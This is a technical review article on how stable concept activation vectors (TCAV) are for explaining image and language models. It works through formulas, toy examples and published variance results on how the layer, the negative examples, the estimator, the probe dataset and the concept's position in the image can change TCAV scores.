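# How stable are concept activation vectors? Evidence across layers, example sets, training runs, architectures and adversarial changes

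## How a concept vector is found and turned into a score

Concept activation vectors are a way to explain a trained neural network in terms that people already use. An image classifier takes in pixels and puts out a number for each class it knows, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It computes these numbers through many layers of intermediate quantities that have no names. Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, mark the pixels that most affected one decision, but they don't show what about those pixels mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed using concepts instead, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and measures how often that concept raises the network's number for "zebra". The result is a number between 0 and 1, called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors").

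One model may score 0.9 for stripes and another 0.6 even if the first doesn't rely on stripes more. The score might have moved by 0.3 if the analyst had picked other pictures, looked at another layer or trained the same network a second time. Judging how likely that is requires some knowledge of how the analyst gets from pictures to a score.

### From pictures to a direction

When a picture passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the picture's activations at that layer. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, the list has 100,352 numbers (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). The numbers serve as coordinates, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

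Choosing a layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part turns a picture x into activations a(x), and the upper part turns those activations into class outputs. If h(a) is the upper part's zebra output for activations a, then the whole network's zebra output for x is h(a(x)).

The analyst then needs positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which are usually random pictures. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, uses 120 striped images and four random sets of 120 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection. All of these are separate from the zebra images used for the test. Smaller sets can also work. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that arms mattered for the class "dumbbell".

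At the chosen layer, the two sets form two clouds of points. The concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction from the negative cloud to the positive one. In the original definition, the analyst finds a flat surface that separates the striped pictures from the random ones, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side. If no such surface separates the sets reasonably well, the layer probably does not encode stripes in a usable form. Good separation shows only that the information is present. The score is meant to determine whether the network uses that information for "zebra".

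### Two ways to compute the direction

Most studies train a linear classifier on the two sets and take its weights as the vector. This is a classifier CAV. Label each example t = +1 if it is positive and t = −1 if it is negative. A linear support vector machine looks for the vector v and offset b that minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − t(v · a + b)) + λ‖v‖²

where the sum runs over all examples and λ sets how strongly the fit penalises large weights. Logistic regression replaces the first term with log(1 + exp(−t(v · a + b))). In both cases v is the normal to the separating plane.

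The alternative needs no training. A difference-of-means CAV, also called a pattern-CAV, is

v = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and m₋ that of the negative ones. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the average of all the examples instead of m₋. A line of algebra shows that this only rescales the vector, by the share of negatives among the examples, so the direction is the same.

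The two families agree under a condition that is easy to state. A close relative of the support vector machine, Fisher's linear discriminant, gives v = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where Σ here stands for the matrix describing how the points spread within each cloud. If the spread is equal in every direction, Σ⁻¹ changes nothing but the length, and the classifier and the difference of means point the same way. Real activations do not spread equally, and a classifier tilts its plane to avoid the noisy directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with support vector machines on seven image networks and found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

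That tilt can make the sensitivity score wrong. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) built a two-dimensional case in which the concept lies along (1, 1) and the model's weights are (1, −1). The two are perpendicular, so the concept has no effect on the output and the correct sensitivity is zero. When they added noise along a line and rotated that line, the difference of means still gave zero, but the support vector machine's result changed with the angle of the noise. They also tested three networks trained on synthetic birds, where each class depends by design on a single body part. The difference of means gave the most extreme scores possible on all three, while classifier CAVs matched it on one and fell short on the other two. Classifier CAVs were better at detecting whether a concept is present in a picture, which is unsurprising because they are fitted to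 separate examples with the concept from those without it.

### From a direction to a score

Take one zebra picture and nudge its activations a little way along the striped CAV. The zebra output rises or falls. The rate at which it does so is the picture's concept sensitivity:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra output changes as each activation increases. Its dot product with v, S(x), gives the rate of change in the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.8 for stripes means that a small step in the stripes direction raises the zebra output for 80% of the zebra images.

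The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an average of yes/no votes, in which a sensitivity barely above zero counts as much as a huge one. Readers usually take scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 to mean positive, neutral and negative influence. But a score of 0.5 can also arise when stripes count strongly towards the zebra class in half the zebra images and strongly against it in the rest.

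### A worked example with four zebras

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the upper part of the network multiplies them, so h(a₁, a₂) = a₁a₂ and the gradient is (a₂, a₁). The striped examples have activations (5, 4) and (3, 2), with mean (4, 3). The random examples have activations (2, 3) and (2, 5), with mean (2, 4). The difference-of-means CAV is (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1).

Replacing the random picture at (2, 5) with another at (4, 5) moves the negative mean to (3, 4) and changes the CAV to (1, −1). The table gives the sensitivities of four zebra pictures under each vector.

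| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (2, −1) | Sensitivity with CAV (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (5, 3) | (3, 5) | 1 | −2 |
| C | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 2 | −1 |
| D | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| TCAV score | | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Swapping one non-striped picture changes the result from "stripes mostly favour zebra" to "stripes mostly count against zebra", even though the network, the zebra pictures and the striped pictures stay the same. The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and each separates its four examples perfectly, so neither check would have revealed the problem.

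Changing only the estimator has the same effect in this example. A support vector machine fitted to the original four examples gives (1, −1), because only the closest points of the two sets, (3, 2) and (2, 3), determine its plane. Two analysts using the same pictures but different estimators would therefore report scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The swap does not change the support vector machine's result, but only because of the particular numbers used here. On real networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues found the mean-based vectors more stable.

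The example is exaggerated. With 120 negatives, swapping one picture shifts their mean by only 1/120 of the distance between the old picture and the new one. When Schmalwasser and colleagues scored the class "ladybug" on the GoogLeNet network, the two estimators gave broadly similar results for which textures mattered.

h includes a multiplication because if the upper part were a plain weighted sum, every picture would have the same gradient and the same sensitivity, and the score could only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the last convolutional layer of its networks for this reason.

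### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a vector with a score. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set. They then compare the scores with 0.5 in a two-sided t-test, using a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for testing more than one hypothesis. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebra at one layer but did not pass the test. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* shows a smaller version with 10 random sets of 50 images, in which "striped" and "zigzagged" pass for zebra and "dotted" fails.

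Nicolson and colleagues use a different baseline, which they call the null: the average score of CAVs computed with random pictures on both sides. They compare it with the scores of 30 concept CAVs, using a t-test that allows the two groups to have unequal spread and a threshold of p < 0.01. The null score is often very close to 0.5 because exchanging the two random sets reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Individual random CAVs can still score near 0 or 1, so a single high score is weak evidence.

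When a concept passes the significance test, its average score differs from the baseline by more than the random choice of negative examples would explain, but the difference may be small. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, an average of 0.54 passes at the 5% level with 500 runs, but with 10 runs the average has to reach about 0.72. A concept may therefore be significant in one study and not in another only because the number of runs differed.

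Each repetition of the test normally reuses the same positive examples, so an unrepresentative set of striped pictures biases all 500 runs in the same way. The layer is fixed too, although Nicolson and colleagues found layers of one network that gave opposite results for the same concept. The test also covers only one trained network, so passing it doesn't show whether the result would hold after retraining from another random start or in a network with a different architecture.

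### What can move the result

The choices that can change a reported result go well beyond the negative sample:

- The positive examples: which pictures, how many, and where in the frame the concept appears.
- The negative examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the vector can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary set. In a skin-cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues replaced random negatives with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Accuracy improved, but CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, came out similar to each other, and the authors no longer trusted the vectors to mean what their labels said.
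- The estimator and its settings. Pahde and colleagues list the penalty strength, the scaling of the activations and the random seed as things that move classifier CAVs.
- The layer.
- The images that vote. Kim and colleagues count over all images of the class, Pahde and colleagues over the images that contain the concept.
- The number of runs, and whether the analyst reports one score or an average.
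- The network itself, meaning both the training run and the architecture.

Any of these can disturb the direction, the score or the conclusion, and one can change without the others. In the zebra example, the direction changed only slightly but the score fell sharply. The direction can also change greatly while the score stays the same. If the toy layer had a third activation with no effect on the zebra output, two sets of examples could produce the CAVs (2, −1, 10) and (2, −1, −10). Their cosine would be −0.90, which is nearly opposite, yet each of the four sensitivities would be the same for both CAVs and both scores would be 0.75. A low cosine between two CAVs therefore doesn't prove that their scores differ. A stable direction doesn't guarantee a stable score either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that in most of its experiments,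 using more random negatives made the vector more stable, but the score from a single run still varied about as much as before.

Some conclusions can withstand more variation in the score than others. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run, which indicates a positive influence, and 0.5 in the next, which indicates none. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is nearly as large, but both scores support the conclusion that stripes push the network towards "zebra". A claim that one network relies on stripes more than another is less secure, because both scores have error and the difference between them may be small.

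## Mathematical results on random sampling of the negative examples

An analyst who draws a new set of random pictures as negative examples gets a slightly different CAV. Over many draws, the CAVs scatter around an average, and probability theory can predict how widely. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the positive examples, the layer and the network fixed and work out how the scatter changes with N, the number of negative examples. They measure the scatter by the total variance, which is the variance of each entry of the vector over repeated draws, summed over all entries.

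### The difference of means

The simplest case takes a few lines. Write z₁, …, z_N for the activations of N independently chosen random pictures, and C₋ for the covariance matrix of one such picture's activations (variances on the diagonal, covariances off it). The vector is

v = m₊ − (z₁ + … + z_N)/N

The mean of the positives, m₊, doesn't change between draws, so it adds nothing to the scatter. The covariance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their covariances, and dividing the sum by N divides its covariance by N². Hence

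Cov(v) = (1/N²) · N · C₋ = C₋/N

and the total variance is tr(C₋)/N, where tr adds up the diagonal. If the activations of one random picture have a total variance of 6, then 30 negatives give a CAV with total variance 0.2, and 300 negatives give 0.02. The typical distance between a CAV and the average CAV shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many pictures. The formula is exact for every N and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution except that its variance is finite.

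In practice the positives are a sample too. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues let both groups vary and obtain

Cov(v) = C₊/n₊ + C₋/N

where n₊ is the number of positives and C₊ the covariance matrix of one positive example. Extra negatives shrink only the second term. Concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept images, have about 50 examples on average. Suppose both groups spread equally, with total variance T per picture. Then 50 positives with 50 negatives give 0.040T, 200 negatives give 0.025T, and an unlimited supply gives 0.020T. Past 200 negatives, at most a fifth of the variance is left to remove. An analyst who keeps the same 50 positives and redraws only the negatives will never see the first term and will underestimate the error.

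### Logistic regression

For a classifier CAV there is no such formula, because the vector comes out of an optimisation. The main theorem of Wenkmann and Garreau covers logistic regression with a penalty λ‖v‖²/2 on large weights. With the positives fixed and N growing,

√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, K)

Here v_N is the CAV from N negatives, v_∞ is the vector it approaches as N grows without limit, and K is a fixed matrix. For large N, then, the CAV scatters around v_∞ in a bell shape with covariance close to K/N. Ten times as many negatives give a tenth of the total variance, the same rate as for the difference of means. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

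- Random pictures surround the average positive example. Whichever direction one moves from m₊, some fixed share of random pictures lies further out.
- The classifier's offset adjusts as negatives come to outnumber positives. It has to fall at a rate that keeps N times its exponential close to a constant.
- The vector v_N settles on some fixed v_∞.
- Very large activations are rare enough. Any layer with bounded activations meets this condition.

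A further technical condition, which excludes rare but enormous vectors, turns the bell shape into a statement about variance.

The third assumption already includes convergence of the vector, and the theorem adds the speed and shape of that convergence. The first assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it requires some random pictures to be more "striped" than the average striped picture. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate it with a plot of two principal components from a small income-prediction network. An image layer, though, can have 100,000 activations, and in that many dimensions a flat surface can nearly always separate two groups of a few hundred pictures perfectly. The theorem describes what happens when N grows far beyond that point, so experiments have to test whether it applies at practical sample sizes.

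The proof also shows where the vector ends up. In the equations that determine v_∞, the positives appear only through their mean and their number. If the random activations follow a normal distribution with mean m₋ and covariance C₋, the equations have the solution

v_∞ = (C₋ + (λ/n₊) I)⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋)

With a weak penalty, this is the direction of Fisher's discriminant. With a strong penalty, the identity matrix I dominates and the direction becomes the difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues find that ridge regression, a least-squares classifier, also gives the difference of means when its penalty is large and the groups have equal size. So as more negatives are added, the two families of CAV converge on the same direction only if the penalty is strong or the activations vary equally in all directions.

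In Wenkmann and Garreau's companion theorem for support vector machines, the loss is an average over all N + n₊ pictures, so the weight of the positives goes to zero as N grows. The limiting problem contains only random pictures, so its solution does not depend on the concept. Giving the two groups equal weight avoids this. For that version, they prove that the total variance is at most 2B²/(λ²N), where B is the maximum length of an activation vector.

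### How closely measured variances follow 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each N they computed 50 CAVs, each from its own N examples, and repeated the procedure ten times. They drew the examples with replacement from a pool of 1,000 images (up to 50,000 items for text), so the measured scatter does not include variation between pools. The main image network was ResNet-50, with the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted. They also tested GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3, a vision transformer, the income network, the language models BERT and SmolLM2, and two models that combine images with text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. In all of them the CAV's total variance fell roughly as 1/N.

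The variance follows the theorem only roughly. The fitted curves have the form a/N + b, where N is the number of negative examples, but the theorem implies b = 0. For logistic regression at "layer2" of ResNet-50, a fairly early block, the fit gave a = 7.71 and b = 0.0999. The terms a/N and b are equal at N = 77. At N = 300, a/N is 0.026, so b accounts for four fifths of the variance. Increasing N from 10 to 300 cuts the fitted variance by a factor of about 7, rather than the 30 that the theorem implies.

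The floor b depends heavily on the estimator. At the same layer, it was 0.488 for the support vector machine and 0.0106 for the difference of means. The derivation above shows that the true floor for the difference of means is zero, so 0.0106 roughly indicates how much of b is fitting error. The logistic floor is nearly ten times that. I would not read the logistic floor as a permanent limit, because the curve only describes values of N from 10 to 300, and the variance may start falling again as N approaches the sizes the theorem covers.

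Another weakness of total variance is that it depends on the vector's length. When the two groups are the same size, a FastCAV vector is half as long as the difference of means and so has a quarter of the total variance, yet both vectors give identical TCAV scores. A total variance of 0.126, the fitted value for logistic regression at N = 300, would mean an average cosine of about 0.99 between two CAVs if the squared length of the average vector were 10, but about 0.44 if it were 0.1. Comparing estimators by total variance therefore requires knowing the vector lengths too. So does interpreting the finding, from tests on the income network, that a stronger penalty lowers the variance, because a stronger penalty also shortens the vector.

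In the same tests, the layer, the scaling of the activations and the optimiser affected the size of the variance, but the downward trend remained. The classifier's random starting point made almost no difference, which suggests that the negative examples are the main source of variance.

### Why the score need not settle when the vector does

Concept sensitivity is g · v, where g is the gradient for one image and v is the concept activation vector. Because it is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score does not fall this way, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

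Take an image whose sensitivity would be μ with unlimited negatives. With N negatives the sensitivity is roughly normal with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where σ² = gᵀKg. The image votes "positive" with probability

p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The variance of the vote is p(1 − p). If μ is zero, p is one half at every N, and the vote remains a coin toss however precisely the analyst knows the vector. If μ is merely small, the vote does settle, but only once N is well above (σ/μ)².

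| μ/σ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Averaging over the images of the class does not necessarily make the score more stable, because every image's sensitivity is computed with the same CAV. If a tenth of the zebra images have zero sensitivity and similar gradients, the signs of their estimated sensitivities flip together, and the score jumps by 0.10 from one draw to the next at every N. The jumps would largely cancel if the signs flipped independently.

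Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the unstable scores to images "on or near" the boundary, but the two cases have different consequences. The variance never falls only if some images are exactly on the boundary, with non-zero gradients exactly perpendicular to v_∞. That would be a coincidence for a trained network and a photograph. (An image with a gradient of zero is always counted as "not positive", so it never flips.) If sensitivities are spread smoothly across zero, the share of images close enough to flip shrinks as 1/√N. The score's variance depends on the square of that share, so it eventually falls as 1/N. A plateau between 10 and 300 negatives is therefore better evidence that the score settles late than that it can never settle.

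The measurements are consistent with this reading. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the score's variance stayed about constant in most settings, but their fitted curves for ResNet-50 show it falling, in some cases steeply. The table gives the factor by which each fitted variance drops between N = 10 and N = 300.

| Estimator and layer | Drop in vector variance | Drop in score variance | Standard deviation of score at N = 300 |
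|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, layer2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Support vector machine, layer3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression, layer2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression, layer3 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means, layer2 | 21 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means, layer3 | 30 | 17 | 0.02 |

(The score curve for the support vector machine at layer3 has the same two constants as the curve for a nonlinear method at that layer, so one of them is probably a copying slip.)

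The score kept improving where the vector did. Part of the plateau seems to come from classifiers whose vectors stop improving in this range, because the choice of estimator would matter less than it does here if images near zero were the whole explanation. The same pattern appears in one layer of BERT, where the score's standard deviation at N = 300 was 0.15 with logistic regression and 0.04 with the difference of means. Some scores were far noisier than any in the table. On the income network, the standard deviation for the concept "female" with a support vector machine was still 0.24 at one layer at N = 300.

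### Several small runs or one large one

Wenkmann and Garreau advise using many negative examples to get a stable direction. To get a stable score, they recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of negative examples, because the average of s independent scores, each with variance V, has variance V/s. They tested this by splitting a fixed total of 2,000 random images into more and more subsets, and the variance of the average fell as the number of subsets rose.

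In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed budget across several runs changes the score being estimated, because smaller runs produce noisier CAVs, whose votes are closer to evenly split between positive and negative. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is positive and equals 0.4 times the noise in a single run that uses the whole budget. That run's vote is positive with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655, and its variance is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226. If the same budget is split into five batches, each CAV has √5 times as much noise. The ratio of sensitivity to noise falls to 0.4/√5 = 0.179, the expected vote to Φ(0.179) = 0.571, and the variance of the averaged vote to 0.571 × 0.429/5 = 0.049. Splitting the budget and averaging the votes therefore removes 78% of the variance but moves the expected vote more than halfway to 0.5.

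Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the strength of the signal. Since the true sensitivity is positive, the ideal vote is 1, and the squared distance from 1 combines both kinds of error. Its mean is 0.345 for the single run and 0.233 for the five batches, so averaging is better here despite the pull. With a ratio of 2, the single run is better on both counts, with mean 0.977 and variance 0.022, compared with 0.814 and 0.030 for the five batches. The V/s rule fails here because V grows as the runs get smaller.

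The pull towards 0.5 also affects comparisons between networks. If one network's activations are noisier than another's, its averaged score will be closer to 0.5 at the same batch size, even when the concept pushes both networks towards the class in the same number of images.

### Replacing the sign count with a smooth function

The alternative that Schnoor and colleagues propose is to spend the whole budget on one CAV and let each image cast a graded vote. They divide the image's sensitivity by its estimated noise, τ, and pass the ratio through Φ:

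vote = Φ(κ S(x)/τ)

The constant κ controls how sharply the vote switches from 0 to 1. For a difference-of-means CAV, τ is easy to obtain. The analyst projects every example onto the gradient g, takes the variance of the projections in each group, and computes

τ² = Var(positives)/n₊ + Var(negatives)/N

S(x)/τ is then the familiar two-sample t statistic, applied to the question of whether positive examples project further along the gradient than negative ones.

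Two values of κ have a justification. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the data and no prior opinion about its size. Schnoor and colleagues call this the calibrated choice. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the vote has the same expected value as the average of s batches but a lower variance. Once the full-budget CAV is known, the batch CAVs scatter around it predictably, so the formula can average the vote over all that scatter instead of over s samples of it. For an image with zero sensitivity, this reduces the variance by a third with two batches and by close to 36% with many.

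The example above shows the four options side by side.

| Method | Ratio 0.4: mean | Variance | Squared error | Ratio 2: mean | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, sign count | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Five batches, averaged | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 | 0.814 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Smooth, matched to five batches | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.814 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
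| Smooth, calibrated | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 | 0.921 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

The matched version beats averaging in both cases, as it must under the model. The calibrated version is close to the best in both, so it is a reasonable choice when the analyst doesn't know the signal strength in advance.

Smoothing does not solve the problem of zero sensitivity. For an image with zero sensitivity in the limit, S(x) and the noise τ shrink at the same rate as N grows, so their ratio keeps the same distribution. The calibrated vote is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is a third of the coin toss's 0.25 but also does not decrease as N grows. A vote whose sharpness did not grow with N would settle at 0.5 for such an image, but its value for every other image would depend on the units of the sensitivity, so rescaling the CAV would change the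 score.

The advantage over averaging also holds for a whole class of images, not just a single image. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched score has the same expected value as the multi-run average and never a higher variance, even though all the images share one CAV. The proof assumes normally distributed activations and a known covariance. It also splits both the positives and the negatives into batches, which is not standard practice.

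Schnoor and colleagues also examined variance on bird photographs from the CUB collection, but they describe those results in plots and text, without a table of values. The reduction of about a third therefore comes from their formula, which closely matches their simulations with normally distributed data, and is not an average measured over real networks.

### How many examples and how many runs

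The dispute is about how to use a fixed total number of negative examples, but that total is seldom fixed. Random pictures are easy to get, and an analyst can add runs while keeping N the same. Adding runs lowers the variance of the average without moving it closer to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues accept this and object only to the extra computation. For the support vector machine at layer2, the standard deviation is 0.06 for a single run and about 0.02 for the average of ten. The income network, with a single-run standard deviation of 0.24, would need about 150 runs to reach the same precision.

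On this evidence, the difference of means is the better estimator for both purposes. It had the lowest floors on ResNet-50, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the lowest total variance for a given computing time on the income data. It is fast enough to use with large N, but once N exceeds about four times the number of positives, collecting more positives is a better use of effort. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of positives and kept the same protocol for the negatives, larger sets of positives gave steadier vectors and sensitivities on images, tables, text and CLIP. The scores also improved, but again less smoothly.

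No single N suits every network. Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating the numbers for each new architecture, layer or implementation, because the constant in front of 1/N changes with all three. Scores from two networks may differ considerably in precision even if both networks are tested with 100 negatives and ten runs, so the standard deviation needs to be measured for each score.

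## Experiments that change the example images and keep the model fixed

As N grows, CAVs computed with negatives from one pool settle on a value, but that value depends on the pool. With unlimited negatives, replacing pool P with pool Q changes a difference-of-means CAV by

v_Q − v_P = m_P − m_Q

where m_P and m_Q are the average activations of the two pools. N does not appear in this expression, so more images can't shrink the change. Two analysts can each get nearly the same vector on every redraw and still disagree with each other. A different set of positive examples has the same effect through m₊.

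### Why a hundred images leave the direction open

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, so a linear classifier on that layer has 100,353 unknowns, one weight per activation plus an offset. With 50 positive and 50 negative images, requiring an output of exactly +1 for each positive and −1 for each negative gives only 100 equations. Unless some of the equations are redundant or contradictory, the solutions form a 100,253-dimensional family. Every solution separates the examples perfectly, but some pairs of solutions have weight vectors that point in almost opposite directions.

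The estimator's rule selects one member. A support vector machine, which penalises long vectors, gives a weighted sum of the examples' activations,

v = Σ αᵢ tᵢ aᵢ

with tᵢ = ±1 for positives and negatives and no αᵢ below zero. Images with αᵢ above zero are called support vectors. In the four-picture zebra example, only the two closest pictures had any weight. In a very large space nearly all of them do. Suppose that the activations, after subtraction of their common mean, all have length L and are perpendicular to one another, as is roughly true of unrelated pictures in many dimensions. Then v · aᵢ = αᵢ tᵢ L², because the other images contribute nothing. Image i reaches the required margin of 1 only if αᵢ is at least 1/L², and the shortest such vector gives every image exactly that weight. With equal groups, the result is the direction of the difference of means.

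Schmalwasser and colleagues found high ratios of support vectors in modern networks, so most negative images help to set the separating plane. To measure how far the direction moves, they paired 60 images per concept from Broden with 30 separate draws of 60 random ImageNet images. On ResNet-50, the average cosine between two CAVs for the same concept was 0.40 with support vector machines and 0.82 with the mean-based FastCAV. For unit vectors, the average cosine between independent draws equals the squared length of their mean. So about 60% of the support vector machine CAV's squared length changed with the draw, compared with 18% for FastCAV.

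The optimiser was not deterministic, which caused some of that movement but can't explain most of it. If the draws had affected the two estimators independently, the average cosine between their vectors could not have exceeded √(0.40 × 0.82) = 0.57. The measured value was 0.84, so the same particular negatives must have affected both.

### Random images or images without the feature

Random negatives do little harm when few of them show the concept, but in a specialised collection many of them often do. If half of all skin lesions have some feature, a perfect detector of that feature gets every positive right but is marked wrong on about half of the random negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, its accuracy is only about 75%.

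Dilution alone would only shorten a difference-of-means CAV. The direction changes when the random images contain several versions of the feature. Clinicians label a feature such as vascular structures as regular, irregular or absent. Let q_r and q_a be the shares of regular and absent cases among the random images. The CAV for "irregular" is then

m_irr − m_random = q_r (m_irr − m_reg) + q_a (m_irr − m_abs)

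This vector mixes two contrasts, irregular versus regular and present versus absent, in proportions set by how common each label is. If the negatives are images labelled "absent", the vector captures only the contrast between present and absent, plus any other differences between irregular and absent cases.

In their skin-cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues ran both versions on a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to recognise melanoma. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, was 0.91. They used 70 images per concept and 30 draws of negatives. For the clinical features, CAV accuracy was 50–65% with random negatives and 60–75% with "absent" negatives, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are possible confounders.

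The improvement from "absent" negatives came with an unwanted similarity between the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures. Their cosine was 0.11, while the regular CAV had zero or negative cosines with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused it, which is geometrically plausible. If the regular, irregular and absent means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the vectors from the absent mean to the other two meet at 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5.

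Sampling error can add to this. If the three groups do not differ at all and the analyst uses the same negative images for two equally large positive sets, the shared error in the negative mean alone gives an expected cosine of about 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compared only vectors from different draws, which reduces the problem, but draws from one labelled category can still share pictures. A cosine of 0.11 is also small, so it is weak evidence that the two vectors mean the same thing and better evidence that neither captures the contrast its label suggests. An analyst who wants to study irregularity itself would do better to use regular cases as the negatives.

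The TCAV scores were still similar with both kinds of negatives, and they were high for irregular features and the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues also distrusted the CAVs from random negatives because of their poor accuracy. The scores may agree because irregular lesions are more often malignant, in which case both vectors would point partly from benign lesions towards malignant ones. The scores would then be high even if the network ignored irregularity.

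### Swapping the whole probe dataset

The positive and negative examples together make up the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same model with different probe datasets and got very different explanations. They conclude that an explanation may not generalise beyond the dataset that produced it.

A difference between datasets doesn't always affect the concept vector. If one collection has warmer colours than another, and this shifts all activations by the same amount, the shift cancels in m₊ − m₋ when the positives and negatives come from the same collection, but not when they come from different ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues take positives from Broden and negatives from ImageNet, so every concept vector contains the difference between the two collections, and a classifier can reach high accuracy partly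 by telling them apart.

A CAV also reflects whatever tends to appear beside the concept in the positive examples. On ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. The hedge CAV is similar because many of the example images show a hedge next to a path or road.

They also tested a case where the right answer was known, using Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains several coloured and textured shapes. In one version only triangles could be red, so every image in the positive set for "red" contained red triangles. "Red" then got a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. In the unaltered version, where every colour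 occurred with every shape, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. The experiment shows that a concept can get a high score because of another concept that appears with it, but it can't separate the effect of the positive set from that of the training data, because the network had also trained on the altered images.

Another problem with probe datasets, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, is that their concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. The melanoma network seems to illustrate the problem, because it ranked lesions well while linear classifiers on its activations struggled to detect the clinical features. A network is unlikely to base an easy decision on a feature that its layers barely separate, unless it encodes that feature in a form that a linear classifier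 misses.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, with a list of D numbers at each position. The CAV has the same layout, so the sensitivity is a sum over positions:

S(x) = Σ g(p) · v(p)

Here g(p) and v(p) are the parts of the gradient and of the CAV at position p. If the positive examples show stripes only on the left, v(p) may be close to zero on the right, and that half of the image would then contribute almost nothing to the score.

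The choice of example images can change a TCAV score from 1 to 0. Suppose three analysts use different images to test the concept "stripes" in the same layer. The layer has one stripe detector for the left half of the picture and one for the right, and the class output has gradient (1, −0.2) for every image. Positive examples with stripes on the left give the CAV (1, 0), a sensitivity of 1 and a TCAV score of 1. Positive examples with stripes on the right give (0, 1), a sensitivity of −0.2 and a score of 0. An even mixture gives (0.5, 0.5), a sensitivity of 0.4 and a score of 1.

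Nicolson and colleagues tested this on Elements with classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". The concepts "stripes in any position" and "stripes on the left" both had high scores for that class, but "stripes on the right" often had a score no different from the null. This variation is informative because the class depends on location. They repeated the test on ImageNet by greying out either the middle or the edges of the concept pictures. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept moved from one side of the null score to the other. They also saw smaller position effects in a vision transformer.

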